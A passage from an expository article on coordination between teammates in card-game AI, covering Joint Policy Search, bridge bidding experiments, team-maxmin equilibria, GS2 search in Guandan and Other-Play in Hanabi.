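JPS starts from one decision, tries each move, goes on to a decision that could follow, and adds up the contributions. It keeps the best combination of moves it finds, or the old strategies if nothing improves on them, so the team's expected reward never falls when the game is small enough to calculate every value exactly. In Tian and colleagues' tests, JPS was 3 to 30 times as fast as re-evaluating the whole game.

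One of the games used to test JPS shows how badly agents can coordinate even with identical rewards and no opponent. The first player sees one of 128 numbers and sends seven yes-or-no signals, and the second player has to name the number. Seven signals are exactly enough, and any code works as long as both players use the same one. Agents trained by self-play with A2C, a policy-gradient method, named the right number 2 per cent of the time. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard way to compute strategies in games with hidden information, reached 85 per cent on average. JPS reached 100 per cent when it started from CFR's strategies.

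The gains in the other games were smaller. The table gives average rewards for the largest version of each.

| Game | CFR | CFR, then JPS | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-signal game | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Small version of Hanabi | 9.11 | 9.50 | 10 |
| Simple bidding game | 10.47 | 10.56 | 10.75 |
| Two-suit miniature bridge | 2.60 | 2.74 | 2.89 |

JPS can also get stuck in a local optimum, because it changes only a few decisions at a time. It did worse when it started from random strategies than from CFR's. In the small Hanabi game, a version that sampled a single hidden state for each decision scored a perfect 10, compared with 9.50 for the exact calculation. Tian and colleagues explain that the sampling noise can help the search escape a local optimum. Because sampling also means that a step can make the team worse, they kept the best result from 100 rounds of search.

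### A test in bridge bidding

Bridge is a card game between two pairs of players. Before the card play, the players bid in turn, and each bid also tells the bidder's partner something about the bidder's hidden cards. An opening bid of two hearts once promised a very strong hand with hearts. Now it usually shows a weak hand with many hearts, and the bid makes it harder for the opponents to find their best contract. If only one partner adopts the new meaning, the other will misread the bid.

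Tian and colleagues first trained a neural network to bid by self-play, then continued its training with an approximate version of JPS. In a small share of training games, the program stopped to search over three turns, one each for a player, an opponent and the player's partner. It varied both partners' choices while the opponent followed the current strategy, and added the moves it found to the network's training data. For comparison, they tried a search that changed only one player's strategy, and ordinary training without search.

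They measured results in International Match Points (IMPs) per deal, playing each deal twice with the teams' seats exchanged. In computer bridge, even a gain of 0.1 IMPs per deal is worthwhile.

| Further training | Score against the starting program | Score against ten other self-play programs |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Search for one partner, 1% | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Search for both partners, 1% | 0.71 | 0.47 |
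| Search for both partners, 5% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Search for both partners, 10% | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The advantage of changing both partners together is plausible but less certain than it appears from the headline figures. The best result in the last column is 0.66, compared with 0.37 for searching with one partner, but the two programs searched in different shares of the training games. When both searched in 1 per cent of games, the gap was 0.10, and each figure has a margin of about 0.11. Against the starting program, the gap at 1 per cent was larger, at 0.25. The advantage nearly disappeared when the program searched more often, which Tian and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

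After 14 days of training with JPS, the program beat WBridge5, a former computer bridge world champion, by 0.63 IMPs per deal over 1,000 deals. The standard error was 0.22, so the win is unlikely to be luck. Luck could much more easily explain the improvement on the previous best program, which had beaten WBridge5 by 0.41 IMPs per deal. That result came from only 64 deals, so its standard error would be almost 0.9 if the results were similarly spread.

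These matches tested only the bidding. A solver with access to all four hands calculated the result of the card play, whereas WBridge5 bids for play in which some hands are hidden. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison somewhat unfair.

The search also covered two partners' turns and the one opponent's turn between them. This would suit a Dou dizhu signal that the partner can answer at once. But if Ann has to save a card ten turns before Bo leads low, a three-turn search would never change both decisions together.

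### What a team can guarantee

JPS improves a pair's strategies but doesn't show how good they could become. Game theorists have defined the best possible result for a team like the peasants, who share a payoff and face one opponent. *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced the definition, and *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) extended it to games in which players take turns.

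In a team-maxmin equilibrium, each teammate has its own strategy, possibly a random one, and the teammates cannot coordinate their random choices. Their strategies give the team the highest expected payoff it can guarantee when the opponent replies as well as possible. For two peasants with strategies *x* and *y*, and a landlord with strategy *z*, the guaranteed payoff is

max over *x* and *y* of [min over *z* of *u*(*x*, *y*, *z*)],

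where *u* is the peasants' expected payoff. No Nash equilibrium is better for the team, as *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) explains, while the worst one can be far below it. In the feed-and-save example, where the landlord's strategy is fixed, the definition picks out the equilibrium worth 0.9 and excludes the one worth 0.6.

Teammates can sometimes do better by agreeing on a plan before play. Suppose the landlord picks red or black. Ann and Bo then each pick a colour without seeing the landlord's choice or each other's, and they win only if both match the landlord.

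If the peasants always pick red, a landlord who knows this picks black and they never win. If each tosses a coin, each matches the landlord half the time, so both match in a quarter of games. No other pair of independent strategies guarantees more. When Ann picks red with probability *p* and Bo with probability *q*, the landlord can limit their chance of winning to the smaller of *pq* and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), at least one of which is always 1/4 or less.

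If Ann and Bo instead toss one coin together before the game, and both pick red for heads and black for tails, they always agree and so win half their games. Neither side can predict the other's choice, but Ann and Bo each know what their partner will pick. The advantage grows with the number of options. With ten colours, independent choices win 1 per cent of games and a shared plan wins 10 per cent.

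Celli and Gatti define the corresponding equilibrium with a correlation device, which randomly draws a joint plan before the game and gives each teammate its own part. The teammates cannot communicate once play begins. In a third version, they can also communicate during the game, so a teammate who saw the landlord's choice could pass it on. The team's guaranteed payoff never falls from one version to the next.

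The Guandan program SDMC randomises its play, so it could matter whether partners randomise separately or together. According to Li and colleagues, SDMC sometimes chooses a move whose Q-value is only close to the highest, which makes it harder to exploit. If each partner randomises separately, it becomes less predictable to its partner as well as to its opponents. Two copies of the program could stay predictable to each other by sharing a list of random numbers before the game, as long as each also computed what its partner would do with every possible hand.

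It is unclear how much a peasant pair would gain from such a plan. Celli and Gatti prove that the loss from lacking communication can be arbitrarily large in specially built games, but in randomly generated games they found that the loss from not communicating during play was extremely small. Peasants also don't need a shared coin flip to pass when a partner has played a king, or to lead a low card to a partner with one card left.

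### Why hidden cards make joint planning expensive

One can treat the team as a single player, or coordinator, who chooses plans for both teammates. As *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) describes, each fixed plan for the coordinator is a set of fixed plans for the teammates, and a random choice among the coordinator's plans is a correlated strategy for the team.

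The coordinator's task is difficult because it has to settle everything before the deal. It has to give Bo one instruction for each situation Bo can recognise, and that instruction has to work across all the hands Ann might hold. For example, it cannot tell Bo to lead low only when Ann holds a 6, because Bo will not know whether she does.

Suppose each peasant can face ten situations that it can tell apart, with two legal moves in each. A complete plan picks a move for every situation, so each peasant has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans, and the pair has about a million joint plans. With twenty situations each, the pair has about 1.1 trillion. Dou dizhu has far more than twenty situations, and often many more than two legal moves in each.

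If the peasants could show each other their cards, a program could treat them as one player who holds both hands. Celli and Gatti prove that when teammates can communicate throughout the game, a program can find the equilibrium in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game tree. Without communication during play, the problem is FNP-hard, whether or not the teammates can agree on a plan beforehand. Researchers know no efficient general method for such problems. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) shows that, for independent teammates, even getting within a fixed distance of the best guaranteed payoff is hard.

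Some methods avoid listing all the plans by building a small collection of good ones. *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024) describes how Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO) can do this for two opposing teams. Each team starts with one random joint policy. The program finds the best mixture of the policies collected so far, trains a new joint policy to beat the other team's mixture, and adds the new policy to the collection. It stops when training produces nothing new. Each addition still requires a best response for the whole team, and according to the paper, plain PSRO is infeasible for large team games.

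*Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (2024) introduces Sequential PSRO, a method that makes that step more manageable. Teammates update their policies one after another, and the method guarantees that the team's reward keeps improving.

A method that guarantees steady improvement can still leave a pair in a bad equilibrium, because neither Ann nor Bo can raise the win rate above 0.6 by changing first. To reach 0.9, the method would have to allow a temporary drop in the win rate, start the pair from different strategies, or evaluate both changes together, as JPS does.

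### Search during a Guandan game

A program can also improve a learned strategy by searching while it plays, as GS2 does with SDMC's strategy in Guandan. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed GS2 for games with too many possible hidden hands to check every one. In *Efficient Subgame Refinement for Extensive-form Games*, they estimate that up to 10³⁰ Guandan game states can look the same to one player.

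At the player's turn, GS2 goes through the following steps.

1. It samples 1,000 arrangements of the hidden cards that are possible given what the player knows.
2. It keeps a small set of them, such as 10, 20 or 30, chosen to cover a wide range of estimated values, from deals that favour the player to deals that favour the opponents.
3. It builds a tree of possible continuations from this set, usually up to ten moves deep, and considers only the two most highly valued moves of each type. To value the positions at the end of the tree, it plays the games out with the learned strategy.
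4. It computes an improved strategy for this smaller game and uses it to choose the move.

The search assumes the opponents know the searching player's exact cards. Ge and colleagues regard this as a cautious assumption that suits Guandan, where good players can often work out one another's hands near the end.

The second step matters because a small number of deals has to represent a very large number. When GS2 kept ten deals at random, it did no better than its starting strategy. Its average score rose with the more varied sets, and rose further when it kept more deals.

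GS2 does not let teammates change their strategies together. In Ge and colleagues' experiments, one player searched while its teammate followed the starting strategy. The search tree treats the teammate's turns as chance events, with probabilities set by that same strategy. If Ann's learned strategy discards the card that Bo's lead requires, Bo's search cannot test what would happen if she saved it.

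In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, one player improved the team's score while the strategies of its partner and opponents stayed fixed. The player's starting strategy was therefore not a best response to theirs, and at least part of its weakness could be corrected by one player acting alone.

In Li and colleagues' tests, GS2 played both seats on its team. It won 56.7 per cent of 1,000 games against SDMC, with a margin of error of about three points, so search improved on SDMC, the strategy it started from. If both copies searched as they did in the earlier experiments, each planned as if its partner followed SDMC's strategy, although that partner was also searching.

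GS2 won 53.0 per cent of rounds and 56.7 per cent of games against SDMC. Against DanZero it won only 50.7 per cent of rounds but 62.0 per cent of games, because its wins were worth more levels.

These matches don't show that search improved cooperation, because a searching player may simply manage its own cards better. The finishing orders show no sign of better teamwork either. GS2 won more rounds than SDMC, but its players finished first and second in 47 per cent of its wins, compared with 48 per cent for SDMC.

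The earlier test with matched and mixed pairs would also work here, comparing teams with zero, one or two searching players. Ge and colleagues measured the average score per round with one searching player, while Li and colleagues measured games won by a whole team, so their results cannot be combined to make this comparison.

Searching for both players at once would take much more computation. A search for one player can start from the deals that fit that player's hand, but the partner does not know that hand, so a joint search would have to plan for every deal that fits the cards already played. Both partners would also have to arrive at the same plan without communicating. Ge and colleagues note that methods such as JPS cannot be applied directly to games with opponents, though they think the underlying idea could help in designing a search for teammates in games like Guandan.

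### Partners who have never met

Partners who train together can also learn habits that only they understand. Researchers have studied this mainly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give hints about colours and ranks, and try to play cards in order onto five stacks, one for each colour. A perfect score is 25.

Two agents that train together by self-play can give a hint any meaning that helps them. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a hint of "blue" that tells the partner to play the first card from the left. Such agents play very well together and have reached superhuman scores, but a partner that did not train with them will take the hint literally and look for blue cards.

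Cross-play exposes the problem by pairing agents from separate training runs. Suppose the agents in each run settle at random on one of the five colours to mean "play your first card". Agents trained together understand the signal perfectly, so the problem doesn't show up in self-play scores. But two agents from different runs use the same signal only one time in five.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) proposed changing self-play to remove the benefit of such signals during training. At the start of each game, the program shuffles the names of the colours for one of the two players. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) explains that the shuffle affects both what that player observes and what it does. When one agent hints "blue", its partner may receive "red" or "green", so a fixed meaning for blue no longer improves their score. A hint about which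 cards share a colour still works, because the cards' colours change names along with the hint.

This training does not rename the ranks, and the resulting agents tend to rely on them. One agent hints at the rank of a playable card, and its partner often plays the card safely without knowing its colour. Separate training runs tend to find the same convention, so their agents can interpret one another's hints. The Other-Play paper reports that its Hanabi agents could play with other programs and with people, but it does not claim a general solution. The designer has to specify which features of the game can be swapped without changing the rules.

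The K-level study also trained agents to favour colour hints. This was difficult without help, so the study added a reward of 0.25 for each colour hint until training settled, then removed the reward and trained the agents for another 24 hours. Results varied from run to run. A temporary reward can therefore steer a team towards one convention rather than another, and reward shaping might similarly steer Ann and Bo towards feeding and saving.

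Other-Play can do little in Dou dizhu, where suits already make no difference and exchanging ranks would change which cards beat which. It could do slightly more in Guandan, where a player with two 4s of different suits could signal by choosing which one to play. A program could block some of these signals by shuffling clubs, diamonds and spades, leaving hearts alone because the wild cards are hearts. But the private conventions most likely to matter in either game concern ranks, passes and types of combination, and shuffling suits would not remove them.

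The mixed pairs in Yang and colleagues' PerfectDou experiments amount to a cross-play test in Dou dizhu. On average, their win rate was only about a third of a percentage point lower than the matched pairs', which suggests that neither program had gained much from private conventions. Human partners, however, may play quite differently from both programs.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners. The designer trains policies that work with several types of teammate, and the agent then uses a new partner's moves to decide which type it has met. The training partners must behave in sufficiently different ways, and in card games the agent also needs time to recognise a partner's type. A Dou dizhu peasant may see its partner make only a handful of voluntary choices before the game ends. A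 Guandan player keeps the same partner for several rounds and could use the first to learn how that partner helps.
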